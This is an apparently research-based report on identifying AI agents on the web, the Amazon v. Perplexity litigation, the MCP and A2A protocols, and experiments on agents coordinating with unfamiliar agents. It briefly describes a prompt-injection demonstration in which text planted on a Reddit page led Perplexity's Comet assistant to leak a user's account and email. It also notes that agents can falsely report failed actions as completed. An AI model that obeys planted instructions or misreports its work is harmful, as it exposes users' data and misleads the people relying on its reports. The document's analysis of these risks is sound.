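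A signature may also cover only part of the request. If it covers only the site's name, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it for other pages on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Operators can reduce this risk by also signing the page's address and adding a random number that the site accepts only once. The contents of a form, such as the quantity in an order, are unsigned unless the operator includes them. If someone steals a private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its list, but the stolen key keeps working at each site until that site refreshes its copy of the list.

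Most requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major write that a site's operator can't learn anything from a missing signature, because the sender could be a person, an honest bot or a bot trying to hide.

A signature is useful mainly because it lets a site link an agent's separate visits. The site can then penalise the agent today for what it did last week, which gives the operator a reason to behave. Unlike a ship's lights, a signature does not show what the agent will do next.

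That penalty is weak if the operator can abandon its address and start again with a new one, which the draft does not try to prevent. Sites could give unknown addresses limited access until they have built a good record. This would make a new address less useful to a dishonest operator, but it would also put honest new developers at a disadvantage.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Web Bot Auth is for operators that want sites to recognise their agents. In a lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, Amazon argues that operators of shopping agents should have to identify them. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. SiliconANGLE reported in November 2025 that Amazon had asked Perplexity about a year earlier to stop using agents on its site. Perplexity agreed, but started again when it released Comet.

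Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* quotes the main points of Amazon's complaint. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves so that it can protect customers' accounts, but Perplexity's Comet browser sent the same browser name as Google Chrome and so looked like a human shopper. Amazon also argues that criminals could hijack Comet's assistant, and that Comet spoils the personalised shopping experience. Brave, a rival browser maker, has demonstrated the hijacking risk. When a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, instructions planted on the page could lead the assistant to hand over the user's Perplexity account and email.

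Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity replies that an agent has the same permissions as its user (Digital Watch, *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*). Perplexity has also accused Amazon of trying to stop customers from avoiding its "pervasive advertising" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

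Educated Guesswork largely takes the user's side. A browser is supposed to serve the person using it, and that person may want an agent that skips sponsored products. Browsers have also long imitated each other's names, because some sites turn off features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's identification includes "Mozilla" and "Safari" as well as "Chrome". Keeping those features is a reasonable explanation for borrowing names, but a weaker defence of Comet's identification, which gave Amazon no sign that the browser was Comet.

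On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if customers had given theirs. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises the reasoning. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the order.

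The appeal depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, which applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon's computers.

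The Ninth Circuit kept its ruling narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as declining to "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left other legal claims open and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, objecting that it does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta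 had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them.

The appeal decided who counts as accessing Amazon's computers under hacking law, but not whether an agent must identify itself. If Amazon wins on its contract claims, any duty to do so could differ from site to site. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, warns that users could then face legal risks if they do not check the terms of every site they visit. He also asks why the law should not support a site owner who has clearly said that agents are not welcome.

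A site's policy affects whether agents have a reason to be honest. Suppose a completed purchase is worth 1 to an agent's user, and if the agent is caught in disguise, the user loses the purchase and also loses access worth 4. If c is the chance of being caught, disguise is worth (1 − c) − 4c = 1 − 5c on average. If a store blocks every agent that identifies itself, honesty is worth 0, so disguise is better unless the store catches at least 1 in 5 disguised agents. Honesty is worth 1 at a store that admits agents that identify themselves, and disguise can never be worth more.

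A ship that shows its lights keeps its right to use the sea, while an agent that identifies itself to a website may be refused access. A rule that agents must identify themselves would be easier to sustain if agents that complied got at least some access. But that would limit a store's freedom to refuse agents, which is much of what Amazon is fighting for.

### Identifiers tied to an accountable person

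A web address may be enough to block a nuisance, but the victim of a fraud needs to find someone who can be held responsible. Hadfield and colleagues describe a proposal from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from AI companies, universities, regulators and standards bodies. Each agent would register with a third party, which would link it to a principal, the person or company legally responsible for it. The agent would then use a pseudonymous identifier, rather like a car's number plate, which others could see but only the registry could connect to a name.

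The registry could also hold a profile of the agent that lists its AI model, the tests it has undergone, its principal and its permissions. The profile would be similar to an Agent Card, which an agent uses to describe itself in one of the current agent protocols, except that a third party would hold the information.

The amount of checking would depend on the risk. For example, a furniture wholesaler might ignore an agent's identity when the agent requests a catalogue, and confirm only that an identifier exists when the agent orders two chairs. For an order of 500 chairs, the wholesaler might ask the registry whether the agent has permission to spend that much. If the bill went unpaid, the wholesaler could use legal process to obtain the principal's name.

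Agents are harder to identify than people because an operator can run a thousand identical copies of an agent, split it into versions that develop differently, or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that record these copies, splits and mergers, and that work whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 orders without a complaint, and its owner makes two copies and gives one of them new instructions. The record is still good evidence about the unchanged copy, which will probably behave as before, but it is much weaker evidence about the other. If one of them later merges with an agent that has a history of fraud, it is unclear which record the merged agent should have. Signatures do not solve this, because a site cannot use them to distinguish two copies that share a key.

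Linking every copy of an agent to a principal solves part of the problem, because a victim does not need to know which of a thousand copies placed a false order if one company answers for all of them. But a stranger dealing with a particular copy needs to predict what it will do during the encounter, and the link does not help much with that.

The privacy objection to a central registry is that it could reveal a lot about people's lives. If a person's agent books medical appointments, applies for jobs and donates to a political party, a record of identity checks on the agent would show much of this. People might also have to keep proving that they are not agents.

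Hadfield and colleagues reply that the registry should collect little data and that most transactions would not require anyone to reveal a name. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive records in escrow and release them only through due process of law after an agent had caused harm. This would protect people from shops that want to identify them, but they would still have to trust whoever held the records, and a data breach could expose many people at once. Web Bot Auth avoids much of this risk by forbidding keys tied to a particular human. A signature therefore identifies a company or a service, but it may not lead a victim to the person who instructed the agent.

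The proposed identifiers are "pairwise", which in identity systems usually means that each business sees a different identifier for the same agent. Two shops could then neither combine their records to track a customer nor warn each other about a dishonest agent. The registry could pass on such warnings without giving a name, but someone would have to decide which complaints were serious enough to share and let the accused principal contest them.

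## Protocols that connect AI agents from different developers

Once a website has identified a visiting agent, the two still need a common way to exchange requests and results, as do two agents working together. Agent protocols provide this. The best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools such as calendars and databases, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other.

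### Who makes the protocols and who uses them

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Before then, a developer whose agent used ten tools might have needed ten different connections. With MCP, the owner of each tool runs a small program called a server, which lists what the tool can do and accepts requests in a standard format. OpenAI began supporting MCP in March 2025. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 likely MCP servers by February 2026, and note that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of computers.

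Google released the A2A protocol in April 2025. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), agents that connect through it do not see each other's tools, memory, AI models or plans. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source software, in June 2025. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August, and the first stable version of A2A followed in March 2026.

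Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others set up within the Linux Foundation. MCP joined in December 2025 and A2A in August 2026. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that the cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft and Amazon can run it. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant, Celia, to agents inside apps.

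These figures are counts of supporters and installations, so they don't measure how often agents meet strangers. Huawei chose the protocol for its own platform, and app developers build their agents to work with Celia, so each side knows roughly what to expect from the other.

### A delivery arranged through Agent2Agent

Suppose a furniture shop's agent needs 40 chairs delivered to a customer by five o'clock on Friday, and it finds a haulage company whose agent it has never dealt with. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets some of the rules for how the two agents interact.

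The shop's agent first fetches the haulier's Agent Card, a file on the haulier's website. A2A fixes the file's location and layout. The card lists the agent's skills, where to send requests and how callers must prove who they are. Some entries are binding. For example, if the card does not offer live updates, the haulier's agent must return an error when a caller asks for them. But the haulier describes its own skills, and the protocol does not check whether the haulier can move 40 chairs. The haulier may also sign the card, much like a web request.

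Next, the shop's agent sends a message asking for delivery to 12 Mill Lane. A2A specifies the message's format, including an identifier and the types of content it may hold, but leaves its meaning to the agents. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 agent protocols and found them much better at carrying messages than at helping agents agree on what they mean. The paper gives the example of an agent told to "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask which Springfield. A2A lets an agent pause a task to ask such a question, but the haulier's agent must first notice that there are two Mill Lanes.

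The haulier's agent may reply with a price of $180 before it takes the job. A2A's documentation, *Life of a Task*, describes using messages this way to settle the scope of the work. The protocol has no specific message type for an offer or an acceptance, so whether $180 is a firm quote or an estimate depends on the wording and on any contract between the two companies.

If the haulier's agent accepts, it creates a task, gives it an identifier and reports its state.

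| State of the task | What it means | What the shop's agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted or working | The haulier's agent has the job | Wait, send more information or ask to cancel |
| Input required or authorisation required | The job is on hold | Supply the information or permission |
| Completed, failed, cancelled or rejected | The task is over for good | Start a new task |

A ninth state, "unspecified", covers anything unknown. A2A specifies the name of each state and which requests are errors in it. The haulier's agent decides when to change state, so "completed" means only that the haulier's agent has marked the work as done.

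In A2A, the result of a task is called an artifact, which here might be a delivery receipt. A2A specifies how the agent attaches the artifact to the task, but not what evidence a receipt should contain. If the receipt has the wrong address, the shop's agent must open a new task to have it corrected and must track which version is the latest, because A2A does not.

### Silence, cancellation and broken promises

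The specification is inconsistent about how quickly an agent must answer. One passage requires an immediate reply, while another makes the caller wait by default until the task finishes or pauses. Ghumare treats waiting as the real default and thinks it is the most likely cause of timeouts in calls between agents.

Suppose the shop's connection drops after a minute. The haulier's agent may have refused the job, may be working on it, or may never have received the request. A2A's rules for sending a message set no deadline after which silence counts as a refusal, whereas the robots.txt standard specifies what a crawler should assume when a server error makes the file unavailable. If the shop's agent sends the order again, two trucks may turn up, because A2A allows the haulier's agent to recognise a repeated message by its identifier but does not require it to. A careful shop agent would ask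 for a list of its existing tasks before resending the order.

The shop's agent can also ask to cancel, but the haulier's agent may be unable to do so, for instance because the truck has already left. The protocol does not specify who pays for the wasted trip.

Suppose the haulier's agent marks the task as completed, but the chairs never arrive. The shop's agent can start a new task to complain, but A2A has no task state for a broken promise and no penalty for one. *PCM* (2026) points out that a signed card or a secure connection proves only who sent a report, not whether the report is true. An agent may report a failed action as a success because it hallucinated or because somebody planted instructions in a text it read.

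A2A is also built for delegation, in which one agent asks another to do work. When two trucks reach a shared loading dock at the same moment, however, each truck's agent only needs the other to wait. The agents could exchange A2A messages, much as ships talk by radio, but both might write "I'll go first", and A2A has no equivalent of the steering rules that determine which ship must give way.

Organisations can agree on stricter rules and use A2A to carry them. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) does this for companies seeking a nuclear reactor licence and the regulator that reviews their applications. In this version, an Agent Card states which proceedings the agent may take part in, tasks stop at set points for human approval, and artifacts become permanent evidence. A working pilot showed that the approach is feasible.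 But a regulator can require applicants to use its rules, and there may be no one with that authority over the trucks at the dock.

### A gap analysis of five protocols

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (June 2026), Kang and Diponegoro asked whether current protocols let a group of agents make decisions together. They drew up six requirements from theories of organisation, research on groups of agents, and rules for businesses. They read the specifications of five protocols and classed each requirement as supported, partial or absent. They counted only features written into a specification, not those developers could build on top of it.

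Besides MCP and A2A, they examined IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP); the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents; and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

| Requirement | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting and removing members | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
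| Structured debate | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Keeping minority views on record | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Referring a decision to a human | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Tamper-evident record of events | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |

No protocol fully met any of the six requirements. In one example, five agents must decide whether a computer system complies with a company's rules, and one objects that there is no evidence of encryption. A2A can carry the objection as text, but it neither marks the text as an objection that the others must answer nor keeps it with the final decision.

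Some of the classifications are debatable. MCP lets a server ask a person for input, and A2A lets an agent pause a task for more information or permission, so another reader might have classed human referral as partial in both. Kang and Diponegoro class it as absent because neither protocol defines when an agent must hand a decision to a person. The ACP column also describes a protocol that had merged into A2A ten months earlier.

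The six requirements suit a committee better than a chance encounter, since two trucks meeting at a dock, for example, do not need to vote. Kang and Diponegoro did not look for rules on right of way, deadlines for replies or remedies for broken promises. Strangers could still use two of the missing features, a reliable record of who sent what and a set way to pass a dispute to people. Kang and Diponegoro note that developers could add all six to A2A through its extension system, but found that nobody had proposed an extension for this purpose.

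### Messages that create duties

A different approach is the commitment protocol, in which sending certain messages creates duties that both sides can work out. In *Tosca*, King, Günay and colleagues (2017) use the example of a merchant's quote, which commits the merchant to ship the goods if the customer pays in time. If time is counted in days and the merchant sends the quote on 1 June, the commitment develops as follows.

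| Event | State of the merchant's commitment |
|---|---|
| The merchant sends the quote on 1 June | Created |
| The customer pays by 11 June | In force |
| The customer does not pay by 11 June | Expired |
| The goods ship within five days of payment | Fulfilled |
| The goods do not ship within five days of payment | Violated |

If the customer pays on 4 June and nothing has shipped by the end of 9 June, the customer's software can determine from the messages alone that the merchant has broken the commitment. Silence now has a definite meaning too, because a quote the customer ignores until 11 June expires.

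The two sides can still reach different conclusions if they have seen different messages. Suppose the customer pays into an escrow account, where a third party holds the money until the goods arrive. The customer expects the merchant to ship, but the merchant may not know about the payment. King and colleagues designed a method that finds such gaps and adds messages to close them, in this case a notice of payment from the customer to the merchant.

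In related research, software controls which messages an agent can send. In *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023), a buyer can answer a quote with either "Buy" or "Reject". If a faulty program tries to send both for the same order, a software layer between the agent and the network blocks both messages. The agent's developer writes the logic for choosing between the two, and the software layer enforces the protocol.

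In *Strabo*, the same researchers (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) applied this idea to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a current Google-led industry standard for shopping agents, and found that it relies on an unstated assumption about timing. Suppose a buyer's agent changes an order from two chairs to four and pays before the shop has confirmed the change. If the payment request arrives before the change, the shop may sell two chairs. In the researchers' formal version, the buyer changes an order by cancelling it and starting another, so it is always clear which order the payment is for.

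A buyer's agent that used the formal version completed purchases from Google's sample shop through a translation program. One developer can therefore adopt such a protocol without waiting for everyone else. The agent took 97 lines of code and the translation program 163, compared with 915 for Google's sample buyer. The test covered only checkout at one sample shop, so it shows that the method is feasible but not that it would work across a market.

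Earlier attempts to give agents' messages formal meanings, which began in the 1990s, did not produce a common language for the web. Yuan and colleagues blame a reliance on hand-built vocabularies, which made these systems too rigid for open settings. Commitments avoid part of this problem because they concern events such as payment and shipment. An agent can check whether a payment message arrived, but not what a stranger believes or intends. The parties still have to agree in advance on what counts as a quote.

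A commitment is also only as reliable as the messages behind it, since an agent can report that it shipped the chairs when it did not. *PCM* proposes that each message carry signed log entries that support its claims. These would expose an agent that reported an action it never took, though they could not show that the chairs arrived undamaged. A request would also carry proof that a named person approved its exact terms, and agents that passed the request on could narrow those terms but not widen them. Someone would still have to act on violations, as the American and Soviet navies did at their annual reviews.

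### Warnings from the history of the internet

Bucknall and colleagues think developers who want to add duties or stronger checks to these protocols should do so early. In October 2026 they compared agent protocols, mainly MCP, with those of the early internet, whose users were mostly academics who trusted each other. In November 1988 a student's self-copying program disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those online, which showed that this trust was no longer enough.

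Fixes to the internet took decades to spread, even when the technology was ready. Engineers had standardised encryption for the web by 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default. The certificates that sites needed for encryption cost money and were hard to install, and a site lost little by staying unencrypted. Encryption became widespread only after free certificates appeared, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on its own sites.

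MCP has already had a similar problem. In March 2025 it gained an optional way for agents to register with servers they had not used before. A later study found flaws in this registration method on 96.6% of the servers tested. MCP moved to a different method that November but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working. In another case, an agent that judged servers by their record would have trusted an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark, which behaved properly through 15 versions and then began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider.

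The comparison has limits, most of which Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. They do not claim to have shown that MCP already has a security deficit. Public money paid for the early internet over decades, whereas companies built agent protocols in months. Many of the weaknesses also lie in the agents themselves. An update to an AI model can remove old weaknesses or add new ones within months, whereas people fall for much the same tricks year after year.

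Their second concern is who controls the protocols. They contrast the Agentic AI Foundation with the IETF, which maintains most of the internet's protocols.

| | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation and MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone, without joining | Anyone can contribute to MCP; organisations pay to join the foundation |
| Who chooses the leaders | Mostly a committee of ten contributors drawn at random | Eight companies each appoint a board member; MCP's two lead maintainers serve for life |
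| How contributors can remove a leader | A petition by 20 eligible participants can start the process | No procedure |

The Agentic AI Foundation had 247 members by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). But its charter limits the top tier to eight members. The next tier shares one board seat, and the others have none. For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter.

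The Agentic AI Foundation argues that competitors support A2A because no single participant controls its governance. That reasonably addresses the fear that one company will dominate, but not the concern that eight companies together hold nearly all the power. Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse the eight companies of abusing that power. They also concede that critics accuse the IETF of corporate capture, and that the most influential tenth of its authors wrote between 32% and 42% of its draft standards in the 2010s.

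Concentrated control might make security easier to add because a few people could order a change, but a case from April 2026 suggests that they might choose not to. The company OX Security reported that MCP's official software passed certain commands to a computer without checking them. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to start, but it would have disrupted existing ones. Anthropic replied that the behavior was not a flaw in MCP and that each application's developers were responsible for the safeguards.

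Who chooses a rule matters more when the rule favours some agents over others, for example by giving priority to those with an expensive certificate. It hardly matters for a rule such as "the truck from the north goes first". Governments can object to a change in the collision regulations, but a small developer has no comparable right to object to a change in MCP.

### The work of public standards bodies

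Public bodies have begun with identity and security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Bucknall and colleagues list two results so far: a concept paper on how agents prove their identity and permissions, and a request for comments on security. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, and a Chinese research academy have also started to develop standards for agents. The IETF's draft on signed web requests also deals with identity, but not with how two agents should behave towards each other.

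Formal standards can also arrive too late. In the 1980s governments and large manufacturers backed an official set of network protocols called Open Systems Interconnection, while researchers were already using the simpler ones that became the internet. By the early 1990s many of the committees writing the official standards were coordinating by email over the internet. Bucknall and colleagues therefore advise governments to work with the protocols that companies already use, as NIST has started to do.

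## Experiments in which AI agents meet unfamiliar agents

Agent protocols specify how two agents exchange messages, but they mostly leave open what each agent will do when their plans conflict. Researchers study that question with games and simulated workplaces, and often find that agents coordinate well with copies of themselves but badly with agents that someone else trained. Ship programs from different builders may have the same problem, but almost nobody has tested them together.

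### Private conventions from self-play

In self-play, an AI system learns a game by playing against or alongside copies of itself. In a cooperative game, the copies can settle on a code that no outsider knows. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game with ten levers. Two players who cannot talk each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

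In one game, two agents score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each and a tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together soon agree on one of the nine and earn 1 point every time. Two agents that trained separately have probably settled on different levers. If each picked one of the nine at random, they match in 1 game in 9 and average 0.11 points. With a stranger, the 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that stands out.

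Hu and colleagues developed a training method, other-play, that steers agents towards such choices. During training, it relabels interchangeable items, such as the nine equal levers, separately for each player. An agent then cannot rely on its partner meaning the same thing by "lever four", so it learns to use differences that relabelling cannot change, such as the other lever's lower payoff.

Researchers tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number. The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them.

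| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task (predicting which cards are playable) | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The standard agents played almost perfectly with themselves but failed with the others. In one pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Twenty members of a board game club scored an average of 15.75 with an agent trained by both methods, compared with 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

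The agents in the table were strangers only in a limited sense, because each had trained by the same method as its partner. Partners also had identical interests. Other-play is itself a sort of convention, because developers would have to agree in advance to train their agents with it. They would also have to list everything in the task that is interchangeable, which is much harder for booking freight than for a card game.

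Later training methods raised the scores further. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) report in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that some agents now score about 24 in Hanabi with separately trained agents of the same kind. But their training did not make them compatible with strangers in general. They score only 4 to 6 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players, although that bot scores 21 with a copy of itself.

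### Naming conventions that form without instruction

Unlike the Hanabi agents, which started from nothing, most current AI agents run on language models that learn from human text. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) asked whether groups of such agents would form conventions without being told to.

The experiments usually involved 24 agents and ten possible names, each a single letter. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one name by about round 15. The oldest model took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

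The agents settled on some names much more often than others, although all the names were equally good. In one model, Llama-3.1-70B, agents with no history were about equally likely to choose Q or M. By the third encounter they chose M about 56% of the time, because their reaction to the same pattern of successes and failures depended on which letter had succeeded. Later encounters strengthened M's lead. A developer who tested one agent on its own would not have found this preference.

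Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other name. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 67% down to 2% (one agent in a group of 48), depending on the model and on which name the group already used. One model's groups abandoned the less favoured name without any outside pressure.

The agents had no information about their partners, but they were all copies of one model and all gained from agreement. Conventions can therefore form easily where the same agents keep meeting, but they are a poor foundation for safety if one stubborn agent can change them. A written convention gives each agent a reference that doesn't depend on its last five encounters, though agents may still drift from the text if most of those they meet ignore it.

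### When groups with different conventions meet

Inside a settled group, every encounter confirms the convention, so an agent has no sign that other groups might use a different one. If an agent from a group that settled on Q meets one from a group that settled on M, each uses the name that has always worked for it, and both lose points.

Trying to adapt may not help. Llama-3.1-70B agents whose only experience was one failed encounter switched to the name their partner had used 95% of the time if they had played Q and 99.5% of the time if they had played M. If the same two agents met again, both would switch about 95% of the time and fail again. Agents with a long record of success might instead keep the names they had been using, but then they would also fail.

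If the two groups merged permanently, they would probably settle on one name. The larger group would have an advantage, but the tipping points suggest that a small group could prevail if the models were biased towards its name. Ashery and colleagues did not mix models and left that to future work. Agents that meet only once have no time to develop a shared convention, so they need to know beforehand which one applies.

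### Pairs of models from different developers

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) put models from different developers together in small cooperative games. In one game, the first player sees either a cat or a dog, and the second player, behind a wall, has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can turn on a light for the second player to see, with no penalty, or remove the wall, with a 5-point penalty. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward.

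The light is an ideal signal if both players know what it means. If the second player always guesses, and reads the light correctly with probability p, the pair averages 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so the light is better only when p is above 3/4. Two strangers who haven't agreed on what the light means have no reason to be that confident.

Many models used the light anyway. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently took "on" to mean a cat, so two copies of it interpreted the light the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing with Gemini, treated "dog" as the natural meaning of "on". Gemini's written reasoning had noted that the choice was arbitrary before settling on "cat". Mixed pairs scored well below the guaranteed 5.

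Pairing a model with a copy of itself did not guarantee success either. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, the model removed the wall in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%. It turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its partner no information. In a variant where models wrote programs to play the game, many chose the light's meaning by alphabetical order. That method fails if one developer describes the game in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

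Other experiments also find weaknesses in teams of identical models. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in teams of ten, where agents lost nothing by helping a teammate, and found no correlation between a model's general ability and its team's results. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), the best model earned only 17.5% of the available coordination score on the hard setting. The difficulty seems to lie in acting jointly, since *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports that a single agent given both partners' information recovered 93% to 99% of the score it got when given the full problem.

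Mixing models does not always cause an extra loss in performance. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams with one copy of Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored between 14.9 and 11.3, the averages for the two models when each played only with copies of itself. This evidence is preliminary and comes from one combination, but it contrasts with the collapse that Hu and colleagues saw. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so they may share many expectations that separately trained game players do not.

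### A shared principle and its limits

Hayler and colleagues also tested a short shared instruction that developers could agree on without knowing the game. The instruction was to avoid any signal or division of roles that could be swapped for an equally good alternative. Models given this instruction in the cat-and-dog game consistently removed the wall and earned 5 points.

The instruction reduced failures in six of nine games when Grok 4.1 Fast played with a copy of itself, and in five when GPT-5.2 did. It did much less for programs that the models wrote in advance. It also made agents too cautious in games where they had time to work out a convention together. Two Gemini agents could earn 10 points with their private code but would earn only 5 by following the instruction.

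An instruction of this kind works when there is a safe alternative to guessing, but another of the nine games has none. Two agents have to swap ends of a tunnel with a stretch wide enough for only one, and they lose a point every turn. Hayler and colleagues modelled the game on a video from July 2024 in which two Waymo driverless cars hesitated at a narrow passage, each yielding to the other. As in the go-or-yield game, one agent has to go first. The rule "the agent on the left goes first" would solve the problem, but it relies on the sort of swappable role that the instruction discourages, so developers would have to agree on the specific rule.

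### What written conventions added for newer models

Chirra and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the previous study, asked the same question with newer models and a different method. They gave each model up to two hours to write a program for playing a game, test it with a copy of itself and revise it. They told each model that the program's eventual partner would come from an independent source.

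On one layout of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 198 points with themselves and 191 with programs from separate runs of the same model. Agents trained by ordinary self-play had averaged 172 with themselves and 36 with agents from separate runs. Programs written by different developers' models also worked together, although some mixed pairs still lost points. The pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best.

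These gains depended partly on what the researchers asked for. When they told the models to maximise the score with a copy, the more capable models wrote programs whose scores differed more between familiar and unfamiliar partners. A developer who tests agents only with each other could therefore make them worse at dealing with strangers, even if the underlying model is excellent.

In Hanabi, the researchers gave some of the models a written guide to the first level of the H-Group conventions, a published set that human players use. They then paired the models with a bot that follows those conventions and with other bots trained on records of human games.

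| Model that wrote the program | Convention-following bot: no guide | Convention-following bot: with guide | Bots trained on human games: no guide | Bots trained on human games: with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |

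The guide added 5 to 11 points with the partner that followed it. With the other bots, two models gained slightly and two lost slightly. This is direct evidence that a written convention can help an AI system work with a stranger, provided the stranger uses the same one.

The guide may have helped partly by telling the models which convention applied. In a separate quiz, the four models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling these conventions, but without the guide they had no reason to expect their partner to use them. The guide's worked examples probably helped too, because the models scored lower on the quiz when they had to apply the conventions to particular situations.

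In both studies, the partners shared a score, so neither had any reason to break a rule or mislead the other. The Hanabi programs also ran without further help from the language model once play began. An agent that makes each decision afresh might follow a written convention less consistently.

### Buying and selling agents in a simulated market

Microsoft researchers simulated a market to study how agents deal with each other when their interests partly conflict. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an AI agent. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a particular dish and has live music. It searches, asks questions, receives offers and pays for one. Both sides gain from a suitable sale, but they disagree about the price, and the businesses compete with each other. The agents are strangers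 in that a buyer does not know a seller's prices or facilities in advance, and the seller does not know the buyer's budget.

When the search tool supplied the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse with a realistic search. Customers' total gains also fell when the number of businesses in the search results rose from 3 to 100, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

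Every model also strongly preferred the first offer it received. Agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first usually gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the smallest advantage, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, was 4.5-fold.

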